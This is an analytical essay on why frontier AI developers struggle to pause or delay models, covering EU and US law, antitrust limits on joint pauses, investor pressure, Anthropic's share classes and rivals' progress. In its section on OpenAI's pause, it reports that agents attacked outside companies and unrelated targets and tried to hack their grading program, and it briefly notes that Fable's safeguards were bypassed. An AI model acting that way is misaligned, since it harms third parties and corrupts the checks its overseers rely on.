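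The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale accidents or misuse, but doesn't itself require them to publish a framework. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the European Commission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

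The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. At the third quarter's rate of sales, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes and OpenAI about every 13. The EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, or 11 days of revenue. That is enough for a board to discuss, but it might still be less than the cost of a long delay. Developers would probably worry more about being forced to withdraw a model from Europe than about the fine.

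The state laws mostly punish a developer for ignoring its safety framework, and they let it rewrite the framework if it does so openly. When Anthropic dropped its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally, it published the new policy and defended it. A company can do the same under SB 53 without paying a fine. Independent auditors could catch a developer that ignores its own rules, but they would presumably accept new rules if the developer adopted them properly.

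Compulsory disclosure can still make a promise harder to abandon. Employees, customers and journalists find out, and the company has to give a reason, which they can later compare with what it does. It also can't easily keep a strict policy on its website while following a looser one in practice. But Anthropic kept attracting researchers after it weakened its policy, so the embarrassment seems bearable.

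These laws may also discourage developers from making firm promises. A company that promises to stop training whenever a model fails a certain test breaks California law if it continues, but it faces much less legal risk if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures." A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, even to a company that fully intended to stop.

EU law leaves less room for this, because the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the Act and not from the company's own promises. If a developer removed a safeguard from its framework without replacing it, the Commission could argue that the developer no longer complied. But the Commission would have to show that the remaining risk was too high, which is harder than showing that a company had broken a written promise. None of these laws would stop a developer from ending a voluntary delay early, unless the developer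 had made the delay part of its framework or the model posed too great a risk.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to pause

US law allows any developer to decide alone to stop work on a model, but it may forbid several developers from agreeing to stop together. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade, and a company that pauses alone has made no agreement with its competitors.

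The legal risk depends on how developers arrange a joint pause. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes one of the most detailed schemes. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already on sale and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work. They all investigate, add protections and resume only when their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

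The proposal has four versions, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how their legal risks differ.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each company deciding for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | A promise to one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower than a joint agreement, but still uncertain |
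| Legal requirement | A law that orders them to stop | Mostly disappears |

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But they usually treat an agreement to limit supply as illegal without considering the reasons for it, because such agreements often exist to raise prices. A joint pause by AI developers could look like one of these agreements. If three developers agreed to release nothing new for six months, customers would have fewer models to choose from and might pay more for the old ones. Customers who sued successfully could recover three times their losses.

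The developers could argue that they had paused for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court decided the question.

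A joint pause is also hard to make both effective and legally safe. Developers would want firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, because otherwise each would suspect the others of secretly continuing their work. But these terms would help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement. Leaving them out would reduce the legal risk but make the pause more likely to collapse.

A developer that doesn't want to pause could also use competition law as an excuse, and no court has ruled on an agreement between AI developers to pause. One test of the developer's sincerity is whether it asks for the law to change. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, have held a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. New guidance from the two agencies would help, but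 it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or prevent private lawsuits.

The simplest solution would be for Congress to order developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Developers' calls for binding rules on the pace of AI would also avoid the conspiracy problem. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

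An official who holds that view has little reason to make joint pauses legal, and might even pressure a company that paused alone. The US government penalised Anthropic for restricting a model, but there seems to be no public case of it penalising a developer for delaying one. A delay takes away nothing the military already uses, so a short one may attract little official attention. The Pentagon would have more reason to object if a delay lasted long enough for Chinese models to overtake the ones it relies on.

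## The case that investors' patience is the limit

Shareholders of a listed developer can react within minutes to a short delay that officials may overlook. People who think investors are the main limit argue that even a company with years of cash can have to change course if the people who price or control its shares want faster growth. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. A safety delay would require even more patience, perhaps while a rival is growing faster.

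Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On the day trading began, Amodei said the company wouldn't let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development. That commitment could fail even if he was sincere, because investors can also put pressure on the people a chief executive depends on.

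### Votes and prices

Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, which lowers the price, or vote for new directors, who can replace the chief executive.

Outside investors often can't use their votes to control a company, because founders keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, usually so that a small group could keep control. This doesn't seem to have hurt investors' returns. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who found that shares in such technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But this may be because the most promising companies are the ones that can insist on these terms.

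A falling price can hurt a company even if its shareholders have no votes. The company doesn't lose any cash, since investors are trading with one another, but it has to give up more of itself to raise money or pay staff. If a company is worth V and raises F by selling new shares, the buyers get this fraction of it:

F / (V + F)

The figures below describe an invented developer before and after its share price halves.

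| | Worth $1 trillion | Worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stake sold to raise $50 billion | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Stake given to staff each year as $10 billion of pay | 1% | 2% |

Anthropic has enough cash that it may not need to sell shares for years, so a low share price would probably affect it first through its staff, whose promised shares would be worth less. It could replace some of the lost pay with cash. If it gave staff $10 billion of shares a year and their value halved, replacing the lost $5 billion would use about 2% of its cash each year. But early employees may hold shares worth many years' pay, and the company could hardly cover all their losses.

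OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the best evidence that investors can influence a developer through its staff. Thrive Capital had no vote on the board, but its plan to buy employees' shares gave the employees a reason to want Sam Altman back.

Meta's experience in 2022 suggests that a founder with enough votes can protect some projects but not everything. The company's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year, while it was spending heavily on virtual reality. Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes, so shareholders couldn't remove him, yet in November he cut about 11,000 jobs. The virtual reality division survived and lost more money in 2023. If founders treat safety the same way, they might keep a position they care about through a collapse in the share price but cut other safety spending.

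### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Before the listing, Anthropic prepared to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. This is some evidence that the founders saw investors as a possible constraint, though founders often want control for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic now has five classes of shares, and only Class A is on sale to the public. The table combines details from Anthropic's S-1, Lichtenberg, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

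| Holder | Shares | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Employees can have the final say on one of the four |
| The seven co-founders | One Class F share | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | Most of the co-founders must agree on how to vote |
| Other employees | Class E | Vote on a few specified matters | No say in ordinary shareholder votes |
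| Ordinary shareholders | Class A | Share the other 49.9% of general votes | Can't outvote the co-founders |
| Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Class N | No vote, except where the law requires one | Shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

Suppose shareholders wanted to end a delay that Amodei supported. If at least four co-founders stood by him, the shareholders couldn't elect any directors. If the co-founders couldn't form a majority, their special share would vote in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so ordinary shareholders could choose three directors, though the co-founders would still have some influence because each owns about 240 million Class A shares. The trust's four directors would outnumber those three, so the shareholders would also have to win over at least one of the four.

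The special share can't be diluted, but it disappears if the company that holds it goes 90 days with fewer than three co-founders remaining in it. Ordinary shareholders would then have much more influence over three of the seats, though the trust would still elect the majority.

Anthropic's directors also have some legal protection because the company is a public benefit corporation. They can put safety ahead of profit in some decisions without breaching a duty to maximise shareholders' returns, so investors who disagree would find it harder to win a lawsuit than at an ordinary company.

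The trust does not fully control one of its four board seats, the "designated" seat. If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. If the employees sided with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three directors, the founders would have three of their own, and the designated director would have the deciding vote. This may be what Mowshowitz means when he writes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

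The share price can also affect a delay through the employees' vote. Staff who had lost half their wealth during the delay might back a director who wanted to end it, though they might back one who wanted to extend it if most of them had joined because of safety.

Going public brought Anthropic many more investors but gave investors less formal power, including less control over the board. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's agreement wasn't public, but loops presumed that it allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

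Nobody knows how strict the trustees would be about safety. Four of the five seats are filled by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. The founders' votes protect a delay they want but wouldn't make them accept one they don't want. The trust has never publicly tried to make them accept one.

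### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of formal control

The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that people appointed to protect a company's mission can lose their power by using it. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that they found only three companies that have ever given such people the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. Several US states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand.

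The Ben & Jerry's case supports the investor view because the directors' formal rights lasted only about a year once they became expensive. But Unilever owned the company outright and could sign the deal itself, and no shareholder has that position at Anthropic.

Fried preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because, before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. He expected the trustees to back down if investors strongly opposed them, which would make the arrangement more stable. On this view, investors could limit a safety position without using their power. It isn't clear whether this power survived the listing in the same form. If it did, and if votes are counted as they are in ordinary shareholder decisions, investors would need the founders' support to use it.

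### OpenAI and developers with rich owners

On paper, OpenAI has stronger protection against investors than Anthropic does. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit that had controlled it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint every director, while Anthropic's trust can appoint only a majority. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto decisions about safety.

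Fried thinks the arrangement is weaker than it looks. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the company's current board, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on it. If they approve a release as directors of the company, they are unlikely to veto it as directors of the Foundation. Fried himself worries more about their successors, who would be no more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

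Investors could also get the rules changed. Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general would have to agree, and they have told the Foundation to focus on safety and security. But OpenAI needs tens of billions of dollars, so it has a strong reason to ask. OpenAI's investors may therefore have more influence than Anthropic's, even though the Foundation has more formal power than the trust.

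Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams don't sell shares of their own, so a delay affects investors only through the parent company. If AI made up a tenth of a parent's value and a delay reduced the value of its AI work by 20%, its shares would fall by 2%. Shares in a company that worked only on AI would fall by 20%. The difference would be smaller if investors thought the parent's other products also depended on AI.

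Founders have a great deal of voting power at several AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Google's founders have roughly half the votes at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. If investors' patience were the main limit, these developers should find it easiest to pause, but by early September 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses. Managers at the other companies may have seen less need to pause or feared falling behind, but pressure from shareholders is a poor explanation for why those companies disclosed no pauses.

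A rich owner can also end a safety position on its own. DeepMind's managers have to persuade Alphabet's managers, who control DeepMind's budget and can overrule it without a shareholder vote. Such a disagreement might never become public.

### The model Anthropic considered in September

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI developers to slow down. A week later, three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Astra (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

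Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Some potential investors told Reuters they were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the market for business customers.

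This seems to fit the view that investors' patience is the limit well. Anthropic was about to ask investors for a record amount of money, and they had begun to doubt the company. Their opinions also mattered more to Anthropic then than they would in November, after they had paid.

But the report doesn't show that investors ended a safety position. Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, which isn't the same as promising to withhold Anthropic's next model. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Other investors weren't worried about Astra, because they thought large companies would be slow to change suppliers. Those who were worried were reacting to a rival's model, so their impatience is hard to separate from competition.

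Some investor pressure may even have discouraged a launch. Rising interest rates had made investors care more about when AI companies would become profitable, and Anthropic's managers were discussing how to balance profitability against spending on new models. Investors who want profits sooner may prefer a company to earn more from its existing models and train fewer expensive new ones.

Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which it discussed in November in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. It isn't clear whether this was the model in the Reuters report, or whether investors' worries affected its timing.

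On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman confirmed that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 and said concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to list. Staying private lets a company avoid the pressure of a daily share price. But OpenAI was also losing money quickly and might have received a disappointing valuation, so safety may not have been its only reason for waiting.

### The November delay and the share price

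The delay Amodei announced on November 30 moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one, according to Nolan. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The shares kept rising after their early jump of about 7%. The table's opening price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), and its low and closing prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Friday's close is calculated from Monday's gain.

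| | Price | Compared with Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | 10% lower |
| Previous week's low | $73.85 | 20% lower |
| Friday, November 27, close | About $92 | |
| Monday, November 30, open | $96.63 | 5% higher |
| Monday, November 30, close | $106.45 | 16% higher |

To estimate the effect of an announcement, economists usually begin by removing the part of the price change that the wider market explains:

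AR = R − βRₘ

A share's abnormal return on a given day is AR = R − βRₘ, where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, and β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market. Anthropic rose 15.86% on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The abnormal return was about 14.4% if β was 1, or about 13% if β was 2.

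Economists normally estimate β from months of trading, but Anthropic had traded for only six days. Its shares had also been very volatile: on Friday, with no announcement of a delay, they rose 10.98% while early reports put the Nasdaq up 2.31% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). That is an abnormal return of nearly 9% if β was 1.

Encryption is probably the biggest complication. After the weekend's rumours, Reuters reported on Monday that Anthropic was planning an announcement about quantum-resistant encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, treated this as the main reason for the stock's rise. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, Anthropic said the next day that it had found a way to break one such type of encryption, but that the result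 had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

The shares were also recovering from a sell-off. Tangermann links their earlier fall to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which hurt AI companies generally. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow every leading developer. Investors may have thought these laws would protect Anthropic's position, or they may have ignored the proposal.

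A six-week delay might be too small to see in the share price. If it only postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors discounted future profits by 10% for each year of waiting, the shares should fall by only about 1%. A six-month delay would lower them by about 5%, and a one-year delay by about 10%. If the shares typically moved by 5% a day, a drop would have to be about 10% to stand out clearly.

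The calculation also suggests that investors would fear a permanent loss of customers more than a wait for profits, which costs them fairly little. If a delay convinced them that Anthropic would lose a fifth of its future profits to OpenAI, the shares should fall by about 20%, even if the delay lasted only six weeks.

Monday's trading is evidence against that fear. If the announcement alone had cut the price by 20%, everything else that day would have had to raise it by about 45%, which is hard to believe even with the encryption rumours. So investors probably didn't see the delay as a disaster, but they may have disliked it slightly, not cared, or approved.

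### Whether investors already knew

Anthropic had disclosed a similar delay in its prospectus before it went public. The company said it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported this on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay.

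The two announcements may describe the same delay, but the published accounts don't settle this. Both concern pre-training, six weeks is more than a month, and Rojas quotes Amodei as wanting to improve "the security guarding its model weights". But Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, and the prospectus described the delay as having already happened, before the original November start date. Anthropic could have delayed one run until November and then postponed it again.

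If there was only one delay, Anthropic decided on it before the listing, so neither its new shareholders nor the money they paid can have prompted it. Investors had also bought shares at $83 after the company disclosed much about the delay. The only news on November 30 would have been the exact dates, the work on alignment, the extra staff and the possibility of an extension. We could then learn even less from that day's price about how investors react to a delay.

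If Anthropic postponed pre-training twice, the delays totaled more than ten weeks, and investors still paid more for shares after the second announcement than they had in the offering. That would be somewhat better evidence of patience than a single postponement.

The second announcement would also have surprised some readers of the S-1. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. He also wrote that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to rivals if that plan failed. A long wait before using each new model to help build the next would affect the plan more directly than a six-week postponement, so it would test investors' patience much more.

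### Whether caution helps the business

Investors may not need much patience if safety makes Anthropic more successful. Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies' strategies, makes a version of this argument in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), where he says the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business".

Thompson argues that developers spend billions on a leading model, then competitors copy its abilities and offer something similar cheaply or for free. Developers therefore have strong reasons to keep releasing better models and to build direct relationships with customers. Anthropic can believe that staying ahead makes AI safer, so it can justify this strategy by its mission as well as its commercial interests.

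Thompson's main example is Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly in April 2026. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The US government then ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had to switch them off for all customers. Thompson asks why a company so worried about Mythos would release Fable and why it would fight the government's order. He finds the decisions understandable for a business and thinks Anthropic's justifications for them make it unusual.

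Anthropic kept Mythos restricted until it had safeguards it thought were good enough, so it would instead say that the safety position ended because it had served its purpose. Amodei thinks responsible practices sometimes attract customers as well as staff. But if Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission, as he says, its mission and its commercial interests sometimes conflict.

There are other reasons to doubt that investors reward caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company has to consider the public benefit. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors liked such sacrifices, the company would have had good reason to emphasise that willingness.

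Safety work that customers notice, such as better security or more reliable models, can probably pay for itself. But customers get nothing new during a long delay, so investors could sincerely support that kind of safety work and still object to the delay.

Thompson's argument also makes it harder to interpret the lack of open conflict between Anthropic and its investors. Investors may be patient, or the founders' control may have discouraged them from complaining. But if Anthropic usually convinces itself that the commercially sensible choice is also the safe one, its investors have had little reason to complain.

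## The case that rivals' progress, not any resource, is the limit

Investors may never need to press a developer to end a delay, because its managers may decide that the delay has become pointless. Suppose a company holds back a model that could help people make biological weapons. The delay protects the public only while nobody else offers a model with the same abilities. Once a careless rival does, attackers can use the rival's model, and the first company loses customers without making the public any safer. Its managers then have a reason to end the delay, even if the company has plenty of cash, chips and loyal staff.

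Rivals can also take a company's customers and researchers, but that only makes its other resources run out sooner, so more money would help for a while. If the company's safety position no longer serves its purpose, more money won't help, and only a longer lead would make the position last longer.

### The staff letter and the September essay

Many employees of AI developers have described their situation in roughly this way. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for an international system to slow AI development. It started with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun people's ability to control it. They wrote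 that each company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The signatories wrote about pressure, which a company might resist by accepting some disadvantage. Reporters often overstated this as a claim that no company can slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to help develop the technical and legal tools that a later slowdown would need, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a pause.

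Unlike most engineers, some of the signatories could slow their employer down. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mowshowitz notes that both companies endorsed the letter. A chief executive who signs such a statement is describing a limit on his own decisions, and outsiders have to consider how much of that limit he accepts by choice.

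Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*), but it thought that a pause by one company would only change who was leading (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped.

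Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay he published in September, called for a slowdown and explained why he hadn't wanted one earlier. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so extra time would have been of little use. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees;
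- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law requires it;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That is also the only one of the three steps that doesn't require Anthropic to slow down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the US lead in AI, which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice both.

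*We Should Slow Down* (2026) raises the concern that the two leading companies, besides competing, also need to pay off their debts and justify their valuations. If so, rivals' progress and money are hard to separate as limits. A company that had borrowed on the assumption that it would lead might be unable to accept second place, even if a company with few debts could.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

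On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It was rich and growing quickly at the time, which makes this the best-documented case for the view that rivals' progress, not any resource, is the limit.

The promise was part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a framework for managing catastrophic risks that set out capability thresholds and the protections each one required. The ASL-3 protections, for example, were meant to stop criminals from stealing a model or using it to make biological weapons. The company wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and the security wasn't ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented" it.

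Even the earlier versions allowed some exceptions based on rivals' behaviour. The table below draws on the policies and on the history of these exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

| Version | Promise | How rivals could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if the required protections aren't ready | Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor |
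| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Much the same | Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent ones and this posed a serious risk to the world |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing protections, and delay the most capable models only in certain situations | Anthropic delays if it has a significant lead, or if every close competitor has strong protections |

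Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved many of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will hold such a model back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

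These promises don't cover the case that worries many safety researchers most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic would then have no significant lead, and not all its competitors would have strong protections, so it has not promised to wait in that case. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

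Anthropic's main reason for dropping its safety pledge was competition. It wrote that if one careful developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. Semafor reported that the head of Google DeepMind had recently raised similar concerns about slowing down alone.

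The company showed none of the usual signs of financial pressure. Twelve days earlier, it had announced that it had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Investors could still have asked for the change privately.

The Pentagon dispute also supports the view that rivals' progress is the limit. Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect, and Anthropic refused it two days later. Within one week, the company gave up a promise that would have constrained it little until some future date, and kept its restrictions on military use at the risk of billions of dollars. Fear of falling behind explains both decisions better than fear of losing revenue does, because a long pause would stop Anthropic from improving its models, while refusing one customer would not.

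But the Pentagon dispute also shows that the rivals view doesn't explain every safety position. Unlike a pause, a developer's refusal to allow certain uses of its own models can survive a rival's success. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, so the military could get similar technology elsewhere. If Anthropic cared only about the outcome, it then had much less reason to keep refusing. It held firm anyway, perhaps because it didn't want its own models used for surveillance or autonomous weapons, whatever others did.

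Anthropic also changed its policy before rivals had forced it to choose. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It made the change because of what it expected rivals to do, which nobody can check against their actual behaviour.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with competition. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the models were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. Political support for regulation had weakened, and some of the protections Anthropic might need later were beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable governments "currently not possible" and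 likely to require help from national security agencies.

A developer that promises to pause until it achieves something impossible has promised to pause indefinitely, which no company could afford even without rivals. Anthropic may therefore have dropped the promise partly because it had promised too much, whether or not its competitors were reckless. But this doesn't explain why the company tied its new promises so closely to competitors' behaviour.

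Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw its February change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much. Williams and Freund were less surprised, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and the promise had always had exceptions. They also note that the company kept its existing protections and promised new public reports on the risks of its models. On their reading, Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested, because its earlier position was already weak.

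### The restriction of Mythos

From February to June 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the general public, though it announced Mythos only in April. It gave up sales of what was probably the most capable model in the world. If rivals' progress is the limit, the restriction should have ended when a competitor caught up.

The dates roughly fit this case. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that US officials had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide the model into restricted tiers. If OpenAI first reached that level in early July, Anthropic's lead in February was about five months, and Anthropic withheld its models from most customers for four of those months.

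But OpenAI's model became a public issue only after Anthropic had released Fable, the version of Mythos with added safeguards. No rival had visibly passed Anthropic when Anthropic ended the restriction. Anthropic's managers may have expected a rival to do so soon, or they may have finished the safeguards, as they said. The US government then ordered a suspension, which lasted several weeks. It had a different cause, so it shouldn't count as part of Anthropic's own safety position.

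Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up substantial parts of its commercial lead, but he gives no dates or amounts, so it is hard to tell how much the company lost. Keeping a model from customers also reduces a technical lead less than pausing training does, since the company can still use the model to build the next one. Quartz reported in June that Claude was responsible for more than 80% of contributions to Anthropic's code. The company could therefore have lost revenue for four months while its research continued at full speed.

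Anthropic may also have given up less through the restriction than it seemed to, because it was short of computing power. It released Fable a month after agreeing to rent the Colossus data centre from SpaceX. Judging only from those dates, it might have ended the restriction sooner if it had had chips to spare.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the program grading them.

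By OpenAI's account, its two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave it time to move work to more secure systems, and the pause ended once that move was complete. It is less clear how long its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for two weeks despite competition, but it doesn't show much about what would end a longer stop. A company that feared its rivals would resume quickly, and so would one that had fixed its security and had no reason to wait.

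Pachocki's comments suggest that OpenAI resumed while its leading researchers still had concerns about the longer term. Around the time OpenAI released its Astra model in early September, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. He didn't say that OpenAI would slow down alone to solve the problem.

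### What other developers' policies allow

OpenAI, like Anthropic, ties its safeguards to those of its rivals. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in April 2025, allows the company to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly announce any change to its requirements, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

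The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends its security and other protections for the industry as a whole. Google says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, measures risk partly by whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe, so a danger counts for less if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

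| Developer | What a careless rival changes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
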